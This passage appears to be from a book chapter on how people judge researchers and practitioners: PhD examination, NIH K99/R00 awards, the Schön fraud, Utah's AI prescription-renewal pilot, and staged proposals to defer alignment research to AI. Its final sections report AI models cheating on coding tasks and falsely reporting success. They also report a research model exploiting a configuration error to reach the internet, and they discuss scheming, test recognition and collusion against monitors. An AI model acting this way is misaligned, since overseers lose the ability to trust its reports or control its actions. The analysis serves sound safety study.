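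A low failure rate would be reassuring if advisers stopped weak students earlier. The education researcher Barbara Lovitts asked 276 professors about this in focus groups, and their answers appear in *How to Grade a Dissertation*, republished by HOMEOTODAY (2011). The professors said that weak students usually drop out, and that the adviser is responsible for holding back a bad thesis. But when a bad thesis reached the committee, members often looked for excuses to pass it, and most deferred to the adviser. The committee's check is therefore weakest after an adviser has made a mistake, which is when it is most needed.

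A doctorate is supposed to certify that its holder can do independent research. Yet the professors in Lovitts's study said that students with merely acceptable theses lacked initiative. Advisers often gave these students topics and ideas and spent a lot of time rewriting their work. The students passed because they had worked hard and done what they had promised. An employer who sees only the degree can't tell these graduates from those who didn't need that help.

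### How far examiners agree

*Consistency and inconsistency in PhD thesis examination* (Holbrook, Bourke and colleagues, 2008) analyzed 2,121 examiners' reports on 804 Australian theses. Only 33 theses, or 4 percent, had an examiner who clearly disagreed with the university's decision. The share ranged from zero in science to 9 percent in engineering.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks. Disagreement counted only if an examiner would have accepted a thesis, perhaps with minor changes, that the university sent back for resubmission, or the other way round. The sample also consisted of completed doctorates, so it left out students who failed outright. And examiners easily agree when nearly every thesis passes. Suppose that two examiners each recommended resubmission for 5 percent of theses, picked at random. They would still agree on

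0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.905,

or about 90 percent of theses. A better test is whether examiners pick out the same weak theses, and the overall figure can't settle that.

The written reports are more informative than the recommendations. Examiners who made opposite recommendations on a thesis often described the same weaknesses, so they may have disagreed mainly about where to set the pass mark. There was one exception, in which two examiners praised a thesis highly while a third attacked every part of it and complained that the student had misread the examiner's own work. The university followed the third examiner, whose report was more detailed and showed more expertise. In another case, all three examiners wanted substantial changes but the university only invited corrections, which Holbrook and colleagues call inexplicable.

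Laboratories could copy the stronger part of this system by having several people review an AI researcher's work separately and give their reasons in writing. A reviewer who has to explain a verdict can't rely as easily on the AI's good record.

### From assigned problems to chosen ones

A thesis shows that a student can finish a project. It is weaker evidence that she can choose the next one, especially if her adviser chose the topic. *From apprentice to colleague* (Laudel and Gläser, 2007) describes becoming independent as a move between two roles. An apprentice works under others' direction, while a colleague chooses her own problems and methods and decides how to publish the results.

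In their account, a researcher has three careers at once: a line of ideas, a standing among other scientists, and a series of jobs. Becoming independent takes longer when these don't advance together, for example when a new lecturer has a secure job but no time for the research she needs to build a reputation. In their pilot study of Australian researchers, the main things that helped were a successful doctorate and a period of intensive research before the first ordinary academic job.

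Early independence has mixed results. *Research independence* (2024), a study of doctoral students in France, found that the more independent students were more likely to start academic careers. Those who did published more articles than their less independent peers but received fewer citations. They may have chosen less fashionable problems, or missed the attention that a well-known adviser attracts.

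The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has an award for this passage, the K99/R00. It works in four steps:

1. A postdoctoral researcher, normally with at most four years' experience, applies. Reviewers score her, her career plan, her research plan, her mentors and her institution. In January 2026 NIH announced a temporary extension of eligibility.
2. In the K99 phase, she does up to two years of research under a mentor. According to NIH, she can't hold a faculty post in this phase, and must give up the award if she applies for an independent NIH grant.
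3. To continue, she must make satisfactory progress and win a tenure-track or equivalent post.
4. In the R00 phase, she receives about $250,000 a year for up to three years to run her own research.

The third step is the strongest part of the scheme. A university that hires a researcher commits its own money and space, so its offer is better evidence of her readiness than a mentor's praise.

The National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, funded 38 of the 245 applications for the award that it reviewed in 2024, according to Gulf Coast Consortia's *K99 Funding info and links 2024* (2026). *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* (Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues, 2024) found that an application's overall score correlated more strongly with the score for its research plan (r = 0.78) than with the score for the candidate (r = 0.65), which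 suggests that these reviewers, too, relied mostly on a document.

Most K99 award winners go on to independent posts. Woitowich, Hengel and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees*, counted 3,456 researchers who received the award from 2006 to 2021. By the end of 2022, 2,701 of them (78 percent) had moved to the R00 phase. The share rises to 89 percent without the 426 recent winners who might still have been in the K99 phase.

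Schmidt and colleagues compared the cancer institute's winners with applicants it turned down. They treated applying for an independent NIH grant as the sign of independence, because postdoctoral researchers usually can't apply for one. This measure misses people who lead groups abroad or with other funding.

| Group | Applied for an independent NIH grant | Won a major NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| K99 winners | 89.8% | 65.6% |
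| Unfunded, but reviewers discussed the application | 55.9% | 32.4% |
| Unfunded, and reviewers never discussed the application | 47.7% | 18.6% |

Reviewers gave the award to the applicants they thought strongest, and the study doesn't adjust for this, so the gaps don't measure the award's effect. A fairer comparison would be between applicants who scored just above and just below the funding cutoff, since they were probably about equally good. The cancer institute has the scores to do this, but outsiders don't because, as the peer reviewers of Woitowich and colleagues' paper point out, NIH publishes no data on unfunded applicants.

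Winners also didn't become independent any faster. They took a median of eight years from their doctorate to their first application, the same as unfunded applicants whose applications reviewers had discussed. More than half of those unfunded applicants became independent, so the award helps a career but, unlike a license, isn't required for independence. Because there are many funders and employers, one wrong rejection seldom ends a good scientist's career, but no single body can stop a bad scientist from working.

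### Jan Hendrik Schön

The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön did well at every stage. He earned his doctorate at the University of Konstanz in Germany and joined Bell Laboratories in New Jersey in the late 1990s. From 2000 he reported sensational results, including superconductivity in organic materials and transistors made from a single layer of molecules. In 2001 his name appeared on a new paper about every eight days, and the leading journals *Science* and *Nature* published many of them.

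Schön's coauthors supplied materials and ideas, but he built the devices, took the measurements and processed the data almost entirely alone. No coauthor witnessed any of the most important results. They saw the finished graphs, as thesis examiners do.

Other laboratories tried to repeat the work and failed. This didn't count heavily against him at first, because delicate experiments often fail when less practiced researchers try them. He also said he had made a crucial insulating layer on a particular machine in Konstanz. Then, in the spring of 2002, the physicists Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen noticed that graphs from different experiments contained identical noise, the random jitter that should differ every time.

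Bell Laboratories asked the Stanford physicist Malcolm Beasley to lead an inquiry. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks. He said he had deleted the raw data because his computer lacked space, and he could not produce a working device. That September, the committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined, and Bell Laboratories fired him. The committee cleared his coauthors of misconduct but questioned whether the senior coauthor, Bertram Batlogg, had been critical enough of such extraordinary results. *Science* retracted eight of the papers that autumn, and *Nature* retracted seven the following March.

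The University of Konstanz revoked Schön's doctorate in 2004, although it had not found fraud in his thesis. State law allowed a university to withdraw a degree from someone whose later conduct made him unworthy of it. Schön sued and won in a lower court, but Germany's highest administrative court upheld the revocation in 2013. By then the revocation made little practical difference, because other physicists had stopped trusting him in 2002.

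In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the people who examined, hired and published Schön tested his ability but took his integrity for granted. Because he was successful, when other researchers failed to replicate his results, the failures looked like their fault. He was caught because he carelessly reused the same noise in different graphs, and a forger who generated fresh noise for each one might have gone undetected much longer.

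### What science relies on in place of supervision

Researchers can work largely unsupervised because others may repeat their experiments, inspect their data, stop trusting them and eventually correct the record. These safeguards take time, and AI systems may produce results faster than people can replicate them.

Replication is patchy even at the pace of human research, because scientists earn more credit for new results than for repeating old ones. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies. Statistically significant results had appeared in 97 percent of the original studies, but appeared in only 36 percent of the repeats.

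A laboratory that can't repeat everything could repeat a random sample. If it repeats a share *c* of a researcher's results, and *k* of them are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If Schön had faked 16 results and someone had competently repeated a random tenth of his work, the chance of catching him would have been about 81 percent. The chance of catching a researcher with a single false result would be 10 percent. Random repeats are likely to expose habitual fabrication but will probably miss a single crucial error, so the laboratory should also repeat every result it plans to rely on for a major decision.

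AI systems could do much of the work of repeating experiments, since many of theirs run entirely on computers. But rerunning the same code only checks that it gives the same answer again. A useful repeat starts from the description of the experiment and uses new code, preferably written by a different model that is less likely to make the same mistake.

Open data is the safeguard that still works best when research moves very fast. Schön controlled the only record of his experiments, but a laboratory can have its computers log everything an AI researcher does, in files that the system can't alter. Software can then search thousands of results for duplicated noise or missing runs. Reviewers would also see the failed attempts that a finished paper leaves out, which thesis examiners almost never see. People would still have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and whether its conclusion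 follows, because the logs can't show either.

Reputation is a much weaker safeguard for AI systems than for scientists. Scientists have reason to be honest because fraud can end a career, although this didn't deter Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist who fabricated data. An AI system faces no such loss, and a good reputation could make reviewers check its work less carefully. The people who publish its work do have reputations to lose, so the laboratory should name someone who is accountable for each important result and has examined the data behind it.

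Slow correction fails almost completely when AI systems work much faster than people. More than two years passed between Schön's first celebrated papers and the last retractions in *Nature*. In that time, an AI system working 30 times as fast as a person could do over 60 years of work, much of it based on the false results.

The laboratory can still control how quickly it acts on results. If its staff can properly check five major findings a week, it could let the AI researcher produce hundreds but use only those five to train or deploy other models. The rest would remain unconfirmed leads. The laboratory would lose much of the speed that made the AI researcher attractive, so it would be tempted to count a quick read as a check.

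## Licensing medical AI: the Utah pilot and the proposals

In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions, which the law normally reserves for doctors and other licensed prescribers. Under the state's agreement with the developer, doctors review every renewal at first, then fewer as evidence builds up.

The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a rule for one company for a limited time to find out whether the rule needs changing. The agency that regulates the profession, here the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign.

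### What the agreement allows

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Suppose a patient has run out of blood pressure pills and can't get an appointment for weeks. A renewal works like this:

1. She creates a free account, proves her identity, and photographs her pill bottle or an old label.
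2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. The system asks why she takes the drug and how well it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness.
4. It approves 30, 60 or 90 more days, or passes the case to a doctor.

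The agreement covers 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. Either the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The last exclusion is not strict, since the memo proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file for apixaban, a blood thinner on the list, and a blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

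Doctors' review becomes lighter in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

These numbers are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If one decision in 1,000 would seriously harm a patient, the chance that the first 250 include no such decision is

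0.999<sup>250</sup> ≈ 0.78.

After 1,250 decisions, the chance is still 29 percent. In phase 3, doctors would review at most a tenth of the renewals, so they would not see most of the harmful ones.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since made the first step stricter. Under the rule now in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 of that group's prescriptions have been reviewed. If the groups match the nine classes on the drug list, moving the whole list to phase 2 takes 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. This is closer to how good residency programs work, since a system that handles blood pressure pills well may still be poor at judging whether an antidepressant is helping.

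The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark. Utah's second agreement, with Legion Health, covers a system that renews psychiatric prescriptions and does set one. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with more than 98 percent of the system's first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Without a pass mark for Doctronic, the office has to decide what is good enough after seeing the results, when the company and its patients may already be counting on the next phase.

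The agreement also does not require the system to be retested after an update, although Doctronic plans to keep improving it using clinical outcomes. As with other modified systems, approval of one version may not be justified for the next.

### Reporting, liability and ending the pilot

Every month Doctronic reports how many renewals its system approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it knows of. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The office therefore doesn't have to hold a hearing or meet a standard of proof, and could stop the system far faster than the Texas board stopped Christopher Duntsch.

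The state has agreed not to penalize Doctronic for practicing without a license, but patients keep their right to sue. Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, and the office describes this doctor as accountable for each order. The signed agreement weakens that accountability, because the licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the AI, as long as the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider.

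Doctronic tried to limit its liability further in its terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now forbids companies in the program from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't yet settled who is liable when medical AI causes harm. She also considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low risk.

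### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The table shows outcomes per 100 requests, converted from the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

| What the system did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6 |
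| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Considered this too cautious | 9 |

Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because second doctors didn't review the first doctors' approvals and might have objected to some of them. Even 97 percent would fall short of the standard for Legion.

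The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. If so, an agreement rate much above 91 percent may be unrealistic, and the office would learn more by checking how serious the disagreements are.

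A bigger weakness of agreement rates is that the doctors judged each case from information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient on an antidepressant has recently learned that she has bipolar disorder, which can make the drug risky, and doesn't mention it. The Surescripts record shows only which prescriptions she has filled, so the system and the doctor could both approve the renewal and count as agreeing. To find such errors, the reviewers would need to see her full medical record or learn how she fared afterward. A laboratory has the same problem if its reviewers read only an AI researcher's summary of an experiment.

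About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, adds that Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. These reports are reassuring about the system and its reviewers together, but they can't show how safe the system would be alone, because a doctor had to authorize every prescription. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office thought the safeguards would protect typical users but acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

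### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter recommending its immediate suspension. They objected to treating renewals as routine paperwork, because each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and drug interactions, and check whether the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without that assessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

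State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They said that a doctor was approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. They also pointed out that the board only advises the department.

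I think the state was right not to suspend the pilot at that stage, because a doctor could still stop each mistake. But the board's criticism is much stronger when applied to phases 2 and 3, and the board should have seen the plan before it took effect. Public Citizen (2026) supported the call for suspension. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) took a milder position, urging the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

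In a May memo, the office addressed one of the critics' main complaints, that the system could renew a drug without access to the patient's full medical record. The office considered requiring either access to the record or a free video visit for renewal, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and note why they decline. By one estimate, 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

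The office also argued that ordinary practice is no better informed. Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills based on their own records, and doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals with little review. The comparison is fair up to a point, since patients who can't renew a prescription may go without their medicine. The memo cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. But it concedes that long-term records matter most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's system handles. A flaw in that system could also affect patients across the state, not just those of one hurried doctor.

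The board didn't get the suspension, but the office has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. It also proposed that the system ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding and planned surgery, and pass the case to a doctor if any answer is yes. A working group from the board now meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals.

### The pilot in December 2026

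Doctronic was still in phase 1 in August 2026, seven months after the pilot began. Its first 12-month term ended in October, and the office has to decide whether to extend it. In late November the office still described Doctronic as one of its pilots in its public answers, but had not announced a decision.

The program has grown. August AI also has an agreement to renew prescriptions. Nolla Health's system is allowed to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, and Expect Fitness's system is allowed to assess patients and give them physical therapy exercises. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which approval for one modest use quickly leads to much wider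 ones. Utah moved from renewals to diagnosis within a year of the first launch, although it gave the new task to different companies under separate agreements.

The rules for the diagnostic pilots are stricter. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. A company can apply for lighter review only after doctors agree with its system at least 95 percent of the time and the system has missed no "hard stops", which are conditions, such as pregnancy, that should block a prescription. The company must report any severe harm within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case without waiting for an investigation. Supervision of an AI researcher should also resume before any investigation.

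### Licensing AI like a practitioner

Utah's agreements are temporary and differ from company to company. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues propose a more permanent arrangement in which regulators would license clinical AI much as they license people. A system would pass exams, work under supervision, and then receive a license for a defined scope of practice. It would have to pass further tests to keep the license, and a regulator could discipline it.

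Bressman developed the argument in a *Health Affairs* article, which TechTarget quotes. He compares the present to medicine before common standards, when patients had little protection from "uneven training and unproven practitioners". The comparison supports shared tests, since a hospital in one state can't easily interpret a pass mark that another state negotiated privately with a company.

Utah is considering a similar model. Under the plan in the state's slides for the medical board, the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would monitor the system through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterward. The slides also list three alternatives, including one in which AI always works under a doctor.

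The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, has drafted a model bill for states that sets levels of autonomy for medical AI and deadlines for regulators' decisions. The levels work much like supervision levels for residents, because a regulator can approve a system for work with a doctor's sign-off before allowing it to act alone. Deadlines would prevent a slow board from blocking a useful system indefinitely, which is a reasonable worry given the delays at Arizona's board. But if an application succeeds automatically when the regulator misses the deadline, an overworked board could license a system that nobody has examined. A safer default would let the system keep working at its current level of supervision.

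Exams are the weakest part of these schemes. In Gray and colleagues' study, doctors with high exam scores had fewer early deaths among their patients, but all of those doctors had spent years treating patients under supervision. An AI system can pass the same exam without that experience, so its score may predict much less.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the language models tested identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people using their usual sources. Users often left out important details or misunderstood the answers. The models were much weaker than today's, so the gap may have narrowed, but an exam that supplies all the facts can't measure how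 well a system gets them from a patient.

Doctronic's application to Utah relied on a somewhat better test, which compared the system with doctors in 500 real urgent-care visits. The system's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. But the company's founders helped write the study, and diagnosing a new illness is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug. A licensing scheme therefore has to rely mainly on supervised deployment, as Utah's does.

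Critics also doubt that medical boards have the expertise to judge software. All 11 members who signed the Utah letter are doctors or physician assistants. They can recognize a dangerous renewal, but they may not know how to test a model or notice that an update has changed it. A board could hire outside evaluators, much as it already asks specialists to review complaints, and Utah plans to have third parties vet new proposals. The obstacle is money, since some boards already struggle to investigate doctors.

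A state license may also not be enough under federal law. The FDA regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, and Utah's agreements waive only state rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots. A company that relies on the FDA's restraint could have to stop if the agency changed its policy. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared the product. This division of work is sensible because the FDA knows how to test products and states know how to supervise practice.

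### Integrity and benevolence in a tool

Unlike Bressman and colleagues, who start from the license, medical educators have started from the task. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues apply entrustment to AI tools used in teaching, such as software that screens medical school applications or assesses the quality of feedback. They propose naming the task, listing its risks, and choosing a level of supervision from a scale made for AI. Educators would choose the level by judging the tool on the same three grounds as a trainee: ability, integrity and benevolence.

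The criterion of ability is easy to apply to AI, because educators can compare the tool's work with that of experts. Gin and colleagues interpret integrity as transparency and honesty. For Doctronic's system, this could mean that it reports which records it checked, flags missing information, and gives the actual reasons for its decision. Regulators can check the first two against the logs that the agreement requires. The third is much harder to check, since a system can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to how it reached its decision.

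Gin and colleagues interpret benevolence as alignment with ethical principles. The word usually also implies caring about people, and a tool can follow ethical rules without caring about anyone. For a tool that does one narrow job, the developer's motives are a more useful thing to examine. Doctors judged many of the Doctronic system's escalations too cautious, and the company's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help patients get their medicine, but a company that wants more customers also has a commercial reason to do it. Someone other than the company should therefore decide how much less cautious the system can be.

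The state can use audits, insurance requirements and the threat of lawsuits to give Doctronic a reason to build a system that serves patients, but these measures don't show whether the company has succeeded. Regulators can check this by following patients and comparing their outcomes with those of people who renewed prescriptions through a doctor.

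## Proposals for deferring to AI on alignment research in stages

Utah can find out how Doctronic's patients do, but a laboratory has no similar way to check much of its alignment research. Several researchers have still proposed ways to hand this research to AI systems in stages.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made an early proposal of this kind in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that people only have to build a "minimal viable product", an automated alignment researcher that can help with the rest of the problem, rather than solve alignment once and for all.

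### Three ways to pass on the work

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer described three tasks that a laboratory could give such a system.

- **One-time handoff:** The system does all the remaining work needed to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) safe.
- **Iterated handoff:** The system builds a more capable successor that people can also trust, and the successor does the same.
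- **Advisor:** The system investigates whether people should trust it with either of the other tasks, and gives its advice.

The advisor resembles a resident who signs off on her own training. Clymer argues that a capable system may know better than its supervisors what the job requires. But the laboratory would first need separate evidence that the system gives honest advice, and the case for following that advice would rest mostly on this evidence.

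A laboratory could also hand over its research without deciding to. Clymer imagines AI agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day while a person still has to press "approve". If checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, proper review would require 500 people working eight hours a day. With a dozen reviewers, the system would be formally supervised but would in practice work unsupervised, at level 4.

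Clymer would hand safety research over to AI agents only if they were both more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replaced. To test capability, a laboratory could remove a year of safety research from a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers the results. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, and he offers four arguments for it that a laboratory could combine.

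The most direct reason to expect a group of AI agents to behave well is that they are roughly aligned at the start and will watch one another for signs of change. A laboratory could also arrange the agents so that any one of them would need the silent cooperation of many others to misbehave. This might work even if none of them were aligned, much as a dictator can stay in power although nearly everyone would like to replace him. Rewards, such as payment for reporting another agent's misconduct, could also help.

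Finally, Clymer argues that more human research would not change the decision. AI simulations of the laboratory's researchers could spend the equivalent of several years studying whether to hand alignment research over to AI, while people checked samples of the logs to see whether the simulations behaved like honest staff.

In Mayer and colleagues' terms, evidence of alignment raises trust (T), while mutual policing lowers risk (R). Rewards rely on an agent's self-interest rather than its benevolence, and they work only if the agent wants something the laboratory can offer.

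Iterated handoff has a further problem, because errors can build up. If each system has a 95 percent chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that ten handoffs in a row succeed is

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60.

The odds improve if each system is better at this task than the one before. If the risk of failure starts at 5 percent and halves with every handoff, the chance that ten handoffs in a row succeed is about 90 percent. Redwood Research hopes for this kind of improvement and calls the necessary starting point the "Basin of Good Deference". A system in the basin is aligned and wise enough to make its successors more aligned and wiser. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but does not know how hard it is to reach.

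### Which research people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) considers safe automation realistic and identifies three requirements for it. People must be able to evaluate the research. They must either prevent scheming or get safe, expert-level work from scheming systems. They must also set aside enough time, data, computing power and staff.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about experimental alignment research, because it resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. That record depends partly on having time to check results. Other physicists exposed Jan Hendrik Schön's fraud only after he had published sensational results for about two years. Carlsmith's optimism therefore applies best to experiments that others can quickly repeat. He worries more about research that nobody can test by experiment or check with formal methods,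 such as an argument about how a much more capable system would reason.

A laboratory could first practice evaluating AI research in other sciences, where a bad evaluation might do less harm. But Carlsmith points out that AI may not be able to automate science broadly until late in a period of very fast progress. By then the laboratory might have lost much of the time it needed for alignment, and the systems might be more likely to scheme.

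### Redwood's tests for deference

In its February 2026 account of deference, Redwood Research expects deference on single tasks to become important well before full deference does. For example, people could decide when to build a more capable model and leave the experiments to AI.

Redwood recommends deferring to the least capable AI systems that can do the job, because it expects weaker systems to be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. This is nearly the opposite of what a hospital does when it gives the most freedom to its most skilled residents. The AI systems would still need to match top human experts in safety research and judgment, and to behave about as well as a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers.

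Redwood proposes several kinds of test.

| Test | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable field | Remove later discoveries in a field such as string theory from the training data, then see whether the system makes sensible progress | Laborious to set up, and less useful for testing strategic decisions |
| Trial work | Give the system real alignment projects, starting with small ones | People can judge only some of the results |
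| Exam | Ask the system to reproduce unpublished research on conceptual questions | Covers narrow skills, and the examiners may be wrong |
| Trap | Give the system an easy chance to cheat | The system may recognize the test |

None of these directly shows how a system will behave on work that nobody can check. Redwood therefore suggests training models under better and worse human oversight, then comparing them on tasks that are harder to check than their training tasks. If behavior gets much worse as oversight weakens, the laboratory should expect bad behavior where there is almost no oversight. If behavior barely changes, the laboratory has some reason to think good behavior will continue there.

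Trials can also include long projects. If a system would work for five months after the handoff at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work. Redwood thinks review is the greater obstacle, since people might need years to judge a project of that size. It expects the tests to help researchers improve their systems but not to provide high assurance, especially if a laboratory has only a few months to run them.

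A pass would mean little if the system were scheming. Redwood sets this problem aside, along with tampering by outsiders and models that behave differently when they notice a test. Setting these problems aside is reasonable for research, but it leaves the plan incomplete.

### When people can't take the work back

Redwood Research expects people to become too slow to keep their share of the work. A competitor or a hostile government might build a dangerous system while a laboratory waits for its reviewers, and the laboratory could lose the lead it needs to respond. Redwood therefore recommends full deference once the AI systems are firmly in the basin. If the handoff starts well, Redwood tentatively gives the systems a better than 90 percent chance of managing the remaining risks with a lead of about a month, though this estimate is a personal judgment and isn't based on a track record.

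Full deference conflicts with revocable permission. An attending can take over an operation, and an airline can replace a suspended pilot, because someone else can do the work. Redwood wants AI systems to accept changes and shutdown through official channels, so people would keep the formal power to revoke permission. But if nobody else could do the research, using that power might leave the laboratory defenseless against outside threats. If the systems turned out to be hostile, the laboratory could no longer count on stopping them.

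The systems' duties would include checking whether deference was going well and bringing people back if that seemed best. Redwood adds a controversial exception for cases where the systems are better than people at managing deference and there is no way to slow down. It thinks that letting the systems repair a problem would then work better than halting.

Suppose that a flaw would cause harm *F*, that the systems have probability *r* of repairing it in time, and that halting would prevent the harm at a cost *S*. Halting is better when

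(1 − *r*) × *F* > *S*.

Redwood's exception applies when *r* and *S* are both high. This is hard to judge because the laboratory would get its estimate of *r* largely from the systems it had begun to doubt.

The exception also applies only if there is no way to slow down, and Redwood would much prefer to have more time. At least short halts are possible. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. A laboratory that wants to be able to revoke the permissions it gives AI should keep an older system that it trusts, and enough people who still do alignment research to take back some of the work.

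### How honest systems could mislead

A handoff could go wrong even if no system were scheming. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a program in which each generation of AI helps to assess the next. The four researchers, from Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that it could produce a convincing but badly mistaken estimate of whether the next system is scheming. Their argument has four steps:

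1. Researchers can't measure alignment directly by giving a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal.
2. People often make this kind of judgment badly. An AI system trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice.
3. Those mistakes pass human review and enter the overall safety estimate.
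4. The laboratory relies on the estimate to deploy the next system, and may not get a second chance if it is wrong.

In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the ether. This mistake put nobody in danger, and experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity later led physicists to abandon the idea.

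Human alignment researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch. There will be more work to review, and some of it may use arguments that people can't follow. AI researchers will also make some mistakes that few people would make, so a reviewer might not look for them. For example, an AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it was being tested for scheming.

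Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. The results show that AI systems can present failed work as finished, but they are weak evidence about undetected errors, because the testers caught the cheating and false reports.

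Sound studies can also add up to a false conclusion. Suppose that a laboratory starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that its next model is scheming. Ten studies then find signs that it isn't, and each halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models work, and that there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the studies show nothing. The probability is then

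0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05,

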